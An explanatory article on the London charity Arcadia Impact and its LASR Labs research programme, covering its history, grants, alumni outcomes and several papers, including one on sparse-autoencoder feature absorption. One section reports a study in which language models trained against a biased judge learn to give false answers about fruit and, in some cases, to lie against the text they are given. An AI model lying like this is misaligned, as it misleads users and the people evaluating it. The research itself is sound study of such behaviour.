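# Arcadia Impact and LASR Labs: AI safety training and research programmes in London

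## How Arcadia Impact began, who runs it and who pays for it

Arcadia Impact is a London charity that runs training and research programmes for people who want to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In its best-known programme, LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), small teams spend 13 weeks writing a technical paper. In its AI Governance Taskforce, experienced professionals write policy research part-time and remotely. Arcadia has also recruited software engineers through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET) to work on open-source tools for testing AI models. Impact First, its arm for students and people early in their careers, runs a shared office in central London.

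This kind of work is usually called field-building, which means bringing people, skills and institutions into a research field rather than doing the research itself. Arcadia's fields are AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI governance, which deals with the laws, standards and institutions around those systems. Arcadia came to both through effective altruism. Students' Union UCL's *Effective Altruism Society* describes effective altruism as both a research field that looks for the best ways to help others and a movement of people who act on the answers. Its followers work on causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI, and many choose their careers with those causes in mind.

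The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, both matter to Arcadia's history. UK AISI tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Coefficient Giving says it has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles funders and advocacy groups.

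### From student groups to AI safety

Joe Hardie, one of Arcadia's two co-directors, described its beginnings in a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar, who writes about field-building. As a student at Sussex University in Brighton, Hardie had started an effective altruism group while knowing little about the movement. Through it he met people who wanted to organise such groups full-time after graduating, and Open Philanthropy was then offering money for this work. London seemed underserved, with strong universities and many able students but little organised activity. The team won its first Open Philanthropy funding while it was still informal and became a proper organisation a few months later.

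That organisation was the London Effective Altruism Hub (LEAH), a community interest company, which is a British type of company that must work for the benefit of a community. It was formed on 18 September 2022, according to CorpSignals' company-data profile *Arcadia Impact Cic*. Erin Robertson, now the other co-director, became a director on 28 November, according to Companies House's *Erin Fay ROBERTSON*. In the same month Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $445,000. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, describes the grant in *London Effective Altruism Hub* as support for a coworking space and for student groups at four universities. The universities were Imperial College London, University College London (UCL), King's College London and the London School of Economics.

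Arcadia Impact's case for starting there, made when it announced its new name, was that the four universities had more than 114,000 students between them and all ranked in the world's top 50, yet their effective altruism groups had never had as steady a supply of organisers as groups at comparable universities. LEAH's staff mentored the student organisers, encouraged the groups to work together and ran retreats. After a little over a year, they reported that the groups had reached hundreds of students and that more than 200 had applied to reading groups. Some had gone on to full-time jobs or research programmes, but Arcadia did not say how many, and applying to a reading group is better evidence of interest than of a change in career.

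The organisation legally changed its name on 14 November 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ARCADIA IMPACT CIC (14362810)*, and announced the change publicly around the new year. The new name no longer mentioned London or effective altruism. The work had barely changed by then. The announcement listed the student groups, an AI safety project called Safe AI London and the coworking space, and it advertised for one person to lead the student groups and another to lead Safe AI London.

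Arcadia changed more over the next two years. Hardie told Gaspar that AI safety had been a small, somewhat niche subject with little press attention until ChatGPT and similar systems made AI's abilities obvious to everyone. Experienced professionals then began looking for ways to contribute, and Arcadia built programmes for them. He described this as an expansion, since Arcadia still did a lot with students. But the three programmes he said it was scaling up are all about AI: LASR Labs, ASET and the Orion Initiative, which develops talent for AI governance.

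In an update on Arcadia's office from about January 2026, Hardie wrote that the charity had been restructuring to focus its core programmes on AI safety, and that Impact First, a new project within it, would support students and early-career professionals. Idealist's undated listing, *Arcadia Impact*, describes the mission of the whole charity in almost the same words as Hardie's description of Impact First. If the listing is older than the update, the charity's former mission became the purpose of one project. Escape the City's careers profile, also titled *Arcadia Impact*, fits the newer focus, describing Arcadia as a charity concerned with making AI safe and giving LASR Labs and the AI Governance Taskforce as examples.

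### Safe AI London and the Impact Research Groups

Safe AI London was Arcadia's first project on AI. At the time of the renaming, its staff promoted the subject to students on technical courses at Imperial and UCL, and ran speaker events and reading groups on technical and governance topics. Students who wanted more could learn machine learning, try a short research sprint, or get help applying to established programmes such as ARENA (a machine-learning course) and MATS (a research mentorship scheme). Socials and retreats were meant to build a community.

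By the time of the 2025 interview, Safe AI London had become mainly a website and a newsletter. Hardie said that Arcadia had done less with it over the previous year than it would have liked because it had been busy with other projects. A large grant in October 2024 had nonetheless listed Safe AI London among its purposes. People were still finding the website and getting in touch, and Hardie was thinking about how to direct them and whether to support AI safety societies at the universities. Arcadia later described Impact First as covering students in general and many kinds of career, so it is not an obvious replacement for Safe AI London, which dealt only with AI.

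The Impact Research Groups did better. In this part-time programme, students, mostly undergraduates, work in small groups on a research question for eight weeks and then present to a panel of judges. The most recent round before the interview had about 40 people. Mentors pitch projects, students state their preferences, and each group works on its project for a few hours a week during term. The streams are animal welfare, global health, biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety. Past projects have looked at how AI companies use and share people's data, alternative proteins in China and Southeast Asia, and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that biosecurity researchers study as a way to disinfect air.

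The programme tries to attract students through research projects rather than the introductory reading groups that effective altruism groups have traditionally relied on, though Arcadia still helps with those. Hardie's impression was that students were keener to do research than to read about it, and Gaspar agreed that a concrete project is easier to advertise. But a research group takes more resources to run because each one needs a mentor, and many participants are new to the ideas and may not stay involved. Hardie said that Arcadia was still working out which approach was best. Most participants are still studying when they finish the programme, so few have job outcomes to measure. Hardie knew of some who had found work in the area they had researched, some who had begun organising groups at their own universities, and some who had moved on to other Arcadia programmes, but he gave no numbers.

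### The coworking space

UCL's effective altruism group started the office that became the LEAH Coworking Space. It opened in 2022 and moved to premises near Farringdon station in May 2023, with 25 desks, call pods and a kitchen. It is meant to give people who work alone or remotely a place to work together. Hardie said in 2025 that more than half of its users were the only people from their organisation there. LISA (London Initiative for Safe AI), a separate and larger office, instead houses whole programmes, including LASR Labs.

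Arcadia Impact's *LEAH Coworking Space*, a funding appeal on the donation platform Manifund with later updates, reports 5,617 visits to the office between July 2023 and June 2024. Arcadia thought the true number was higher because people forgot to sign in. About 81% of visits over the years had come from professionals and the rest from students, even though Arcadia's main business had been student groups.

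Arcadia's case for the office rested largely on productivity. In June 2024 it surveyed 57 users, who reported an average of 6.8 extra productive hours a week because of the space. Arcadia multiplied this by the 45.1 different people who came in an average week, leaving out guests, and by 4.3 weeks in a month:

45.1 × 6.8 × 4.3 ≈ 1,319 extra hours a month

At $50 an hour, the extra hours would be worth about $65,900. The office had cost £140,090 over the previous year, or roughly $15,200 a month, so on these figures the benefit was more than four times the cost. Even at $12 an hour, the extra hours would cover the cost. The cost excludes staff salaries, but Arcadia estimated that managing the office took only ten hours a week.

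The 6.8 hours is the weak point. Users had to guess how much they would have got done elsewhere, and people surveyed about an office they chose are likely to think well of it. As a rough check, visit records show about 2.4 visits a week per regular user, so each visit would have to add nearly three productive hours, or somewhat more than two after correcting for missing sign-ins. Visits in the first months at Farringdon averaged about seven and a half hours. Someone whose alternative is a desk in their bedroom could gain two or three hours a visit, but that is a high figure for an average. Arcadia itself called the measure noisy. A later survey of 39 users, which has the same weakness, gave a similar figure of 7.3 hours. Its users also reported an average of 9.5 new connections each, of which they considered 4.7 impactful.

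The office moved to a space of about 35 desks in the same building, and the monthly cost per desk fell from £467 to £360. Arcadia also began to charge users, with discounts or free membership for students and small charities. It had expected the fees to cover about a third of the costs, but they covered about 15%, and grants continued to pay for most of the rest. The space is now called the Impact First Coworking Space.

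### Leadership and legal form

Arcadia had seven full-time staff in 2025. Hardie and Robertson directed it together, with Hardie concentrating on operations and Robertson working mostly on LASR Labs. Of the other five, one worked on LASR Labs, one on ASET, one on the Orion Initiative and one on the AI Governance Taskforce. The fifth supported the student groups and ran the Impact Research Groups, so Arcadia had moved far from the work it began with. Hardie was still reporting on Arcadia's behalf in about January 2026.

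The organisation also changed its legal form. It was registered as a charitable incorporated organisation on 27 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales (*ARCADIA IMPACT*). CorpSignals lists the old company as "converted / closed", which suggests that the charity is the same body in a new form. The co-directors, Hardie and Robertson, had been directors of the company but are not trustees of the charity. Its four trustees, Adam Jones, Jorgen Ljones, Zuzana Sperlova and Conrad Kunadu, hold legal control and all took up the post on the day of registration.

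A charity can spend money only on the purposes set out in its objects, and Arcadia's are broad. The first is to educate the public about catastrophic and global risks, with specific mention of AI, and the second includes providing cheap or free office space to charities and non-profits. The objects also mention poverty and animal welfare, so the focus on AI is a strategic choice that the trustees could reverse. Charitable status has also brought relief from business rates, the tax on commercial property, which at one point made up 19.4% of the cost of the office.

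The company filed its accounts for the year to 30 September 2023 in June 2024. Hardie told Gaspar that its core budget for 2025 was about $1.6 million, not counting a few additional projects.

### The grants and the risk of a single funder

Most of that money has come from Open Philanthropy. The table shows its grants to Arcadia and to LASR Labs, with amounts in pounds where the funder stated them.

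| Award date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | London Effective Altruism Hub | $445,000 |
| November 2023 | Arcadia Impact | $405,254 (£318,410) |
| October 2024 | Arcadia Impact | $1,635,580 (£1,256,600) |
| No date given | LASR Labs | $288,732 (£230,010) |

Together they come to about $2.8 million. The 2022 grant was for effective altruism groups and the office. The 2023 grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact*, was for the office and for effective altruism and AI safety groups at the same four universities. The October 2024 grant was nearly twice the size of the first two combined, and Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact* lists LASR Labs and Safe AI London among the projects the grant supported. The separate grant to LASR Labs was for what Open Philanthropy called its AI safety fellowship programme.

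Open Philanthropy's label for the work shifted in the same direction, from growing the effective altruism community for the 2022 grant to building capacity to reduce global catastrophic risks for the next two. Hardie attributed Arcadia's turn towards AI to new interest from professionals, and that may well be the main reason. But the turn also followed the interests of Open Philanthropy, which paid for nearly everything, and the record does not show how much each influence mattered.

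LEAH may have had an even earlier grant. In August 2022, a month before the company was formed, Open Philanthropy gave Sam Glendenning $125,000 to help found an organisation that would assist effective altruism organisers at top London universities. The description matches LEAH, and the timing fits Hardie's recollection that the funding came before the formal organisation. However, the connection is only probable, because the grant notice does not name LEAH and Hardie did not mention Glendenning in the interview.

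Other income has been small by comparison. Arcadia appealed on Manifund for six months of office rent, and the donations paid for about a week and a half. Office users also pay fees, and ASET has had a contract with UK AISI.

Hardie spoke warmly of Open Philanthropy as a funder. The two organisations had built up trust over several years, and Open Philanthropy had never rejected a proposal outright, though it had sometimes given less than Arcadia asked for. He also said Arcadia would be in serious difficulty if the funder changed its priorities or pulled out for some other reason. He wanted more sources of money but thought they would be hard to find. Gaspar thought most organisations in the field were in the same position and would stay there until another major philanthropist arrived.

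The October 2024 grant alone was about as large as the whole core budget for 2025. Funding priorities can also change. Open Philanthropy at one point handed its funding of effective altruism student groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. It kept funding AI safety groups but stopped paying stipends to part-time undergraduate organisers. That decision concerned the student groups themselves, and full-time staff who ran programmes for students could still apply. But Arcadia usually raises money for all its projects in a single application, so a similar decision about its own work could affect every programme in the same year.

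## How LASR Labs works and where its participants go

LASR Labs began outside Arcadia. In its forerunner, AI Safety Hub Labs, early-career researchers worked in groups of three to five, and each group wrote a paper under a more senior researcher. AI Safety Hub (2023) named 22 participants in that summer's five groups. They worked full-time or part-time for 12 weeks and were unpaid because the organisers were short of money. The programme did have a £37,359 grant from Open Philanthropy (*AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*). The organisers had mainly wanted to get people started in AI safety research, and were pleasantly surprised by the quality of the papers.

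LASR Labs had its present name by the time it called for applications for summer 2024, when it offered full-time work in teams of four at the LISA office. Arcadia was running the programme by October 2024, when Open Philanthropy's large grant to the charity included funding for the programme. LASR Labs has run two cohorts a year since 2025.

| Cohort | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hub Labs | Summer 2023 | 12 weeks |
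| Summer 2024 | Summer 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Spring 2025 | 10 February to 9 May 2025 | 13 weeks |
| Summer 2025 | 28 July to 24 October 2025 | 13 weeks |
| Winter 2026 | January to April 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | 20 July to 16 October 2026 | 13 weeks |
| Winter 2027 (planned) | 11 January to 9 April 2027 | 13 weeks |

LASR Labs is unrelated to the British government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which is also called LASR. The government laboratory is a partnership with universities and industry that began in November 2024, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*.

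### From application to paper

Applicants to LASR Labs send a CV and a few written answers, take a coding test (now called a skills assessment), and then have an interview. Hardie told Gaspar that one round in 2025 drew about 500 applications and that Arcadia had brought in contractors to help read them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to the field, gives the cohort size as 12 to 16 people, which implies that about 3% of applicants got in. The 2024 cohort had five papers and teams of four, so it was probably closer to 20 people, or about 4% of 500 applicants.

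LASR Labs has no formal requirements, but it has raised its expectations. For spring 2025, it asked for strong quantitative skills and at least some experience of machine learning. For the next cohort, it wanted experience of machine-learning engineering and an ability to explain how a project would lead to a real benefit. Robertson (2024), in *LASR Labs*, a message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, asked for about two years in a relevant postgraduate programme or industry job. Past participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google, and some had doctorates in physics or chemistry but no direct experience of AI safety research. Hardie said most already understood AI safety fairly well and cared about it, perhaps because Arcadia advertised among people who were thinking about it.

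The programme opens with "week 0", when participants study and criticise a handful of possible projects and learn how each line of research is meant to reduce the risks from AI. At the end of the week they say which projects they prefer, and staff form teams of three or four. LASR Labs starts with the choice of project because equally well-executed projects can differ greatly in importance. It considers this choice a research decision, and often the one that most affects a project's value.

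Week 0 gives participants little time to judge which projects are promising, a skill that LASR Labs itself says often takes years to learn. Participants also choose from a short list, and two from the 2024 cohort praised the projects as "well-scoped", which suggests that supervisors had already done much to define them. Week 0 is therefore probably more useful as practice in judging research than as a way to find the best question, which depends largely on who the supervisors are and what they propose.

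Each team then has 12 weeks to write a paper and submit it to a conference or workshop, or post it online as a preprint. The staff provide career coaching, talks, workshops on writing and engineering, and help staying on schedule. In 2026 they added guidance on automating parts of the research.

The stipend was £11,000 for every cohort from spring 2025 to summer 2026 and rises to £15,000 (about £1,150 a week) for 2027. Participants also get food, office space, travel to London and help with visas. This support should make the programme possible for considerably more people than in 2023, when only those who could go without pay or fit the research around other work could take part.

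LASR Labs named six supervisors for winter 2026: Kola Ayonrinde, Noah Siegel, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Stefan Heimersheim, David Africa and Robert Kirk. Many supervisors work at the kind of organisation that participants hope to join. The 2027 call lists employers for nine current and recent supervisors. Africa, Magda Dubois and Satvik Golechha work at UK AISI, and Callum McDougall and Bartosz Cywinski work at Google DeepMind. Heimersheim is listed under both Google DeepMind and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and Krasheninnikov under both Cambridge and Anthropic. Andrew Draganov works for Arcadia. Felix Hofstätter, who was a participant in 2023, works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

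### The LISA office and similar programmes

The teams work at LISA, which opened in September 2023. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues made the case for London: it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, its government was interested in AI safety, immigration was easier than in the United States, and it had many able people who could not or would not move to California. LISA is a charity in its own right, separate from Arcadia's Safe AI London project, although its legal name, given in the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, is almost identical to the project's.

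LASR Labs's neighbours there include Apollo Research, the policy institute IAPS, the journalism organisation Tarbell, and two other training programmes, ARENA and Pivotal. LISA's strategy overview also lists Leap Labs, a small AI research company, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Being in the building can lead to a job. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that she met the company's first full-time research hire, an ARENA graduate, in the office.

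Other programmes prepare people for similar careers. ARENA, which Fox describes as a four-to-five-week bootcamp, teaches the machine-learning engineering that LASR Labs expects its applicants to know already. MATS is much larger. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round (MATS, 2026). After two stages of screening, MATS applicants choose particular mentors, who rank them, whereas LASR Labs admits people before showing them the projects. The summer 2026 MATS programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London, and offered $15,000 plus housing and $12,000 for computing.

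ERA, another fellowship, also favours individual work, as its *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists each fellow's project separately. LASR Labs considers the Pivotal Research Fellowship, MATS and ERA among the programmes most similar to its own, and calls them all excellent. It recommends its own programme to people who want to produce an academic paper and like working in a team where members hold each other accountable.

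A team of four working full-time for 12 weeks can put 48 person-weeks into one paper, compared with 12 for a fellow working alone. The format also lets one supervisor guide three or four people on a single project. This is useful because MATS concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. However, participants may not get the project they wanted, and an employer looking at a paper with several authors cannot easily tell who had the ideas.

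### The 90% figure

LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It says they have joined UK AISI, Apollo, Geodesic Research, the EU AI Act office, OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and Arcadia's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Earlier calls for applications listed Leap Labs and def/acc, a start-up incubator. Many other alumni have continued to work with their supervisors or are doing PhDs in AI safety.

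The percentage is fairly new. The calls for both 2025 cohorts named destinations but gave no overall figure. It was in use by March 2026, when the recruitment email *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) included it. Thomas-Walters found it only in recruitment posts and found no impact report or retrospective from LASR Labs. The calls do not state who collected the data, how many alumni they cover, or how long after the programme anyone checked. If the figure goes back to 2023, the cohort sizes suggest it describes between 60 and 75 people.

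The calls also don't define "work in AI safety/security", which could mean only salaried jobs or also include doctoral research, unpaid work with a former supervisor, or another fellowship. The choice of definition can make a large difference. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This included 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing independent research.

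Missing answers can matter even more. The MATS survey had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni it covered, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 56 were working on alignment. The true share among all the alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't respond were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. For this reason, MATS treats the results of a later alumni survey as an upper bound.

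LASR Labs has far fewer alumni to trace, and its staff could look up nearly all of them in a few days. The 90% figure is plausible, given the named employers and the results from MATS. A table showing how many people from each cohort are in each kind of work would settle most doubts about it.

### What participants would have done anyway

Such a table would still not show how much of the result LASR Labs caused. The programme takes about one applicant in thirty, prefers people with research or industry experience, and attracts many who already want to work on AI safety. Some are already doing research when they arrive. Szablewski, for example, a Cambridge computer science graduate, presented research on AI in December 2025 and joined LASR Labs the following month.

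Willingness to work unpaid is another sign of participants' commitment. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important result in the MATS report, because people that committed are the most likely to have entered the field without help. The argument applies even more strongly to the 2023 cohort of AI Safety Hub Labs, who all worked unpaid.

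However, motivation and ability may not be enough to get a job. Fox and colleagues observed that many strong researchers still struggled to find AI safety jobs after MATS or a relevant PhD, because there were few openings. A published paper and a supervisor's recommendation could well decide whether such a researcher gets hired. LASR Labs promotes itself in roughly these terms, promising participants a published result and evidence that they can do research.

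But if jobs are that scarce, helping one person get a job may mean that someone else does not. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the participant would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. In the later MATS survey, from 2025, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do. A better CV or reference mostly affects who gets hired, although it can also help an employer find a good candidate faster.

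Participants in the 2024 cohort rated their likelihood of recommending LASR Labs at 9.25 out of 10 on average. One wrote that the programme had given them the confidence to do productive research, and another now intended to work on AI safety full-time. The organisers chose these comments for an advertisement, and people can enjoy a programme that does not change their careers. Still, a count of job titles would not measure greater confidence or a firmer intention to stay in the field.

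Outside evaluations of such programmes are rare. AI Safety Camp, which also forms project teams, commissioned one from the consultancy Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin (2024) disclosed in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that both of the firm's directors were alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently. They also warned, in a passage that Thomas-Walters quotes, that the camp drew people already interested in AI safety, who might not have needed it to enter the field. None of the 17 programmes in the audit, including LASR Labs, had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

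Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Selection scores are noisy, so the two groups should be about equally able, and a difference in their later careers would be a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect. The main measure would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which is usually public on LinkedIn. One LASR cohort is too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data, and would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use it.

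Ryan Kidd of MATS, who is also on LISA's founding team, gave the fullest reply of any organiser. He wrote that MATS exists mainly to get strong people into AI safety careers faster, and that someone with a better option, such as an immediate job, would presumably take it. He also mentioned Coefficient Giving's detailed investigations of MATS, which the funder has never published. When another commenter suggested admitting some applicants by lottery, Kidd objected that this could waste the time of scarce mentors when advanced AI might be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants would not change who got in, and that measuring how long each person took to find a first job would directly test whether a programme speeds people up.

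A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, raised a harder problem. In their experience, the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieved more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison of borderline applicants would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without a programme. This is a plausible assumption, but a study of borderline applicants could not test it. Such a study could still show whether funding a few more places was worthwhile, which matters for a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants.

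## What LASR Labs teams have published

LASR Labs's papers are easier to assess than its effect on careers, because anyone can read them. Most of the information about where they were accepted comes from the programme's calls for applications, which list NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, and workshops attached to them. Workshops usually take shorter or less finished work and reject less of it, so a main-conference paper is the stronger result.

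In 2023, when the programme was called AI Safety Hub Labs, four of the five groups had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, according to LASR Labs. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024. LASR Labs told applicants for summer 2026 that half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort were accepted at NeurIPS itself.

LASR Labs' call for winter 2027 lists three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of them an oral presentation, and a best-paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop, but gives no titles. The NeurIPS programme (*Oral 4A Language Model 2*) identifies the oral as *A is for Absorption*, which a team from the 2024 cohort wrote. If the other two were the successful half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers, that cohort wrote four. All the highlights in the call date from 2025, although two more cohorts had finished by the time applications closed.

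Acceptances have therefore moved from workshops towards the main conferences. But the oral came more than a year after the team finished the programme, and LASR Labs had at first counted the same work as a workshop paper, so a tally made soon after a cohort ends can miss that cohort's best result. Acceptance shows only that reviewers found the research sound and interesting, and its value for AI safety depends on the content. Three papers, one each from 2023, 2024 and 2025, give a fair idea of the range, and all three credit the programme.

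### Models that learn to give false answers

One of the 2023 groups studied how to tell whether a language model is lying or just wrong. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues started from a definition by their supervisor, Francis Rhys Ward, and his co-authors, under which an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe. Because it is contentious whether language models have beliefs, the group defined belief in terms of behaviour.

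A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question. Its revealed belief is what an observer can infer from a choice it makes, such as whether it suggests a banana or an apple to someone who needs potassium. It has an accepted belief if its answers change when the text it is given changes. By these definitions, a model lies when its stated belief is false and conflicts with its revealed or accepted belief.

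The main experiment imitated a human evaluator with a blind spot. The group had GPT-4 add questions about fruit to a set of reading-comprehension questions. They trained two judge models to mark answers as true or false, but reversed the labels on all the fruit questions for one of them. They then trained several language models to give answers that this biased judge would mark as true. Each model saw about 2,600 examples, and the share about fruit ranged from none to all.

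Larger models learned the judge's bias more precisely. They gave false answers about fruit while remaining more truthful on other subjects, and they needed fewer fruit questions to learn the difference. When all the training questions were about fruit, the false answers spread to other subjects. GPT-3.5 then answered only 13% of a mixed test truthfully. Half of that test was not about fruit, so at most 27% of its answers to that half were true. Putting two correct examples in the prompt doubled GPT-3.5's overall score and raised the smaller Llama 2 7B's from 15% to 48%.

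Some of the false answers met the group's definition of a lie. The trained GPT-3.5 answered that apples were high in potassium when the text stated that they were low in it, and that they were low when the text stated that they were high. To be wrong both times, it had to use the information it was contradicting. When a user asked if it was sure, it also confirmed that apples were square, although nobody had trained it to stand by its answers.

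However, the group found these cases by hand and did not count them, so the percentages measure false answers, not lies. Most of the results also have a simpler explanation. A model rewarded for wrong answers about fruit could learn to work out the right answer and reverse it, without intending to mislead anyone. Hofstätter and colleagues offered only an informal argument for intent, so their main claim is about lying, not deception.

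*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception, covers the fruit experiment and attributes it to Ward. The reviewers took it as a sign that more capable models might deceive more selectively, such as when they know an evaluator is mistaken. The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and later work has found that deception can also become rarer as models grow. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, presented at ICML, researchers used lie detectors during training to choose which answers humans should check. With one setting of the detector, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion. Size may therefore matter less than what the training rewards and how well people check the models' answers.

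### Sparse autoencoders and feature absorption

*A is for Absorption*, the NeurIPS oral paper, is about a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A common theory is that each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that a model can hold more features than it has numbers because the directions can overlap slightly. This overlap makes any single number hard to interpret.

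A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate the features again. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(Ea + e)

â = Df + d

Here a is the model's activation, and E, e, D and d are numbers that the SAE learns. The function σ typically turns negative values into zero. The entries of f are the SAE's latents, and â is its attempt to rebuild a from them. In the standard version, training minimises

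‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activity of all the latents, weighted by λ. This penalty should keep all but a few latents inactive at any one time, and researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable concept.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that the penalty itself can defeat this hope when one feature implies another. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. Suppose that a general "parent" feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific "child" feature in 5%, always together with the parent. Both have a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. If each has its own latent, the expected penalty, leaving out λ, is

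0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30

But the child's latent could instead point halfway between the two directions and represent both features at once. The parent's latent would then have to fire only for the 20% of inputs that contain the parent alone. SAEs commonly fix the length of each decoder direction at 1, so the child's latent would have to fire at a strength of √2 to rebuild both features. The expected penalty becomes

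0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27

Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the arrangement with the lower penalty. In the result, called feature absorption, the parent's latent still looks like a detector for the parent feature but never activates when the child is present. In their own proof, Chanin and colleagues let the combined direction be longer than 1, which lowers the penalty further, to 0.25.

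They also trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When the child occurred only with the parent, absorption occurred. If the parent's strength varied, or the child sometimes occurred alone, absorption was often partial, and the parent's latent fired weakly rather than not at all.

#### The test on Gemma-2-2B

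The team looked for absorption in Google's Gemma-2-2B, a language model for which Google DeepMind had released a large collection of SAEs. They used a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a token (a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit). For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that identify the first letter directly from the activations. None of the SAEs matched the probes.

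In one SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of information about the letter.

The team then tested whether the model used this information by setting one latent at a time to zero (ablation) and measuring how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the part of this latent along the "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The latent for "short" had therefore absorbed the fact that the word starts with S, and the model relied on the latent for that information.

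To measure how common absorption was, the team looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly even though none of the SAE's main latents for the letter activated. They counted a token as a case of absorption if another latent had an ablation effect at least 1.0 greater than the next largest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025). The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

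Absorption rates varied widely between letters, and were higher in SAEs that had more latents or allowed fewer to be active at once. Chanin and colleagues plotted the rates without giving an overall figure, but they found absorption in every SAE they tested, whatever its size or sparsity. These included hundreds of published SAEs and a few that they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

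The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text. More importantly, all the measurements on language models are about spelling. The toy argument applies to any feature that implies another, so a latent for deception could have similar gaps, but the team did not measure how often that happens.

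#### How other researchers have used the finding

Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the team, according to its summary on the forum LessWrong, *[Paper] A is for Absorption*. By 2026, researchers outside LASR Labs were using absorption to judge new SAE designs. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argued in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that many features need more than one direction. For instance, the months of the year form a ring inside Mistral-7B. The paper's SAE therefore represents a feature with a group of directions. It showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but its reconstructions were less accurate in matched comparisons on GPT-2.

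Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R* (ICML 2026), attribute absorption to a different cause. Ordinary training handles each input separately, so an SAE may represent the same concept with different latents on different inputs. Their method encourages the SAE to be consistent. Researchers thus agree that absorption is a real defect, but they disagree about its cause and have not found a remedy without drawbacks. Two outside groups have built on the result, which is better evidence of its influence than a conference acceptance.

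How much absorption matters depends on what the SAE is for. The SAE can still reconstruct the activation, so no information is lost, and Chanin and colleagues even suggested using absorption to discover which features imply others. Gaps in a latent are probably tolerable for someone exploring a model for unexpected concepts, but they are a serious problem for someone who needs to detect a concept every time it appears. However, anyone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it can train a probe instead.

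### A cheap monitor for high-stakes conversations

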